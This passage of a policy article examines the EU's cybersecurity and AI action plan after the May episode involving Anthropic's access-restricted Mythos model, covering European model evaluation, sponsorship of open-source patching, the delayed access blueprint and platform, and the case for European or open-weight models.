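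The separate EU evaluation capacity is meant to measure how dangerous models are and how well companies limit the risks. The Commission wrote in the plan that most of the leading organisations that do such tests before a model's release are outside the EU. It will invite bids to set up a European evaluator, which must cover hacking and may also cover areas such as biotechnology.

A European body with skills similar to AISI's might have changed more in May than the platform would have. Anthropic had already let AISI test Mythos Preview, so such a body would have been a natural candidate for the same arrangement, and its findings could have given the AI Office more information than Anthropic's own account of the model. But skill does not guarantee access, since Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the tests of a later version.

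### Helping the people who write the patches

The Commission wants ENISA to match important open-source projects with sponsors, such as governments, infrastructure operators and manufacturers, that can lend them skilled people or AI tools. This less prominent part of the plan might have done the most good in May, but the Commission plans a first trial by the end of 2026.

The scheme addresses flaws that maintainers know about but have not fixed. In the plan, the Commission cited an industry estimate that 98% of codebases contain open-source software. One patch to a widely used component can protect thousands of hospitals and banks, including those that will never have access to a restricted model. If European sponsors had helped maintainers fix even a fifth of the roughly 455 serious flaws that were unpatched in May, about 90 would have been fixed.

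The Commission also plans a competition for AI systems that help fix flaws, because AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them. Neither measure needs Anthropic's cooperation, although sponsors with access to the best models could probably help more.

A finished patch still has to reach the hospital's computers, and the Commission's plan relies on member states and ENISA to speed that up. The plan allows governments to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms, to scan systems for flaws and recommend patches. This could help organisations without their own team, provided someone then installs the patches.

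### Have the blueprint and the platform appeared?

The Commission set the end of 2026 as the deadline for both, but neither appears to have been published or opened by early December.

On 9 October Stanciuc reported that ENISA and the JRC were still building the platform. The European Commission's *EU action plan cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, an undated web page, also describes the blueprint and the platform as work to be done. Drafts may exist, and the Commission may still meet its deadline.

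The delay matters more for the blueprint because Anthropic and OpenAI have already written their own rules for choosing users, and European organisations are applying under them. The longer the Commission takes, the more it will have to persuade the companies to change selection systems already in use, which it could have influenced at the start.

### The case for a European model

If a European company had a model as capable as Mythos, the EU would not depend on decisions in San Francisco or Washington. In Parliament's May debate, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei called for "equivalent firepower", Agence Europe reported. Alessandro Ciriani, an Italian conservative, wanted advanced European models and more computing power. Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová, a Czech member of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, wanted the money spent instead on infrastructure protection, security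 tests and practical exercises.

The best argument for building European models is that others can switch off foreign ones. The Commission made this argument in the Action Plan, less than a month after the American export order. It added that the capability gap would grow each year, so not building European models might cost more than building them. The argument is stronger for defence, because a military would not want to send details of its weaknesses to a foreign company.

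The obvious candidate is Mistral, the French AI developer. Stanciuc reported that in October Mistral promoted its Large 4 model as the strongest open-weight model built outside China. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Press reports have also linked Mistral and the French bank BNP Paribas to a European alternative to Mythos. A real alternative would have to find flaws and judge their seriousness about as well as the best American models do, and a model's European origin is not evidence that it can. Customers may not wait for Mistral to catch up. Stanciuc cited a report that a large German technology company had replaced Mistral with Chinese open models.

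The main objection is that Europe lacks the computing power and capital to compete. The Commission largely accepts this. It estimated in the plan that building Europe's own frontier AI would take hundreds of billions of euros, which public money could only partly cover. Under its current budget, the EU is spending about €200 million on AI for cybersecurity, at most about a thousandth of that estimate. This money is for security tools, not for training a frontier model, but the comparison shows roughly how far existing programmes are from the goal.

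A smaller model built only for security would be cheaper, but it might not be good enough. Anthropic and Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office both linked Mythos's hacking skill to its general abilities. If they are right, a developer cannot easily produce that skill without also paying to develop the general abilities.

The Commission has started several projects that could narrow the gap. It has awarded computing time on European supercomputers to a group called EUROPA to build an open-source model in all 24 EU languages. It is also consulting governments on a public fund that would buy stakes in large technology projects and attract private investors. These projects may eventually produce a strong European model, but they could not have provided a substitute for Mythos in 2026.

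Until then, Europe can run others' open-weight models on its own computers. The JRC already does this with Chinese models, without asking their developers for special access. A foreign government cannot remotely switch off a copy that runs on a European machine. The Commission also plans to offer access to EU-supported computing centres to organisations that want to use available models for defence.

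Open-weight models are an imperfect fallback because they are months behind the best closed models and criminals can download them too. A European bank that uses one could at least look for the flaws that attackers with the same model are likely to find, and could continue if Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew the bank's access to their models.
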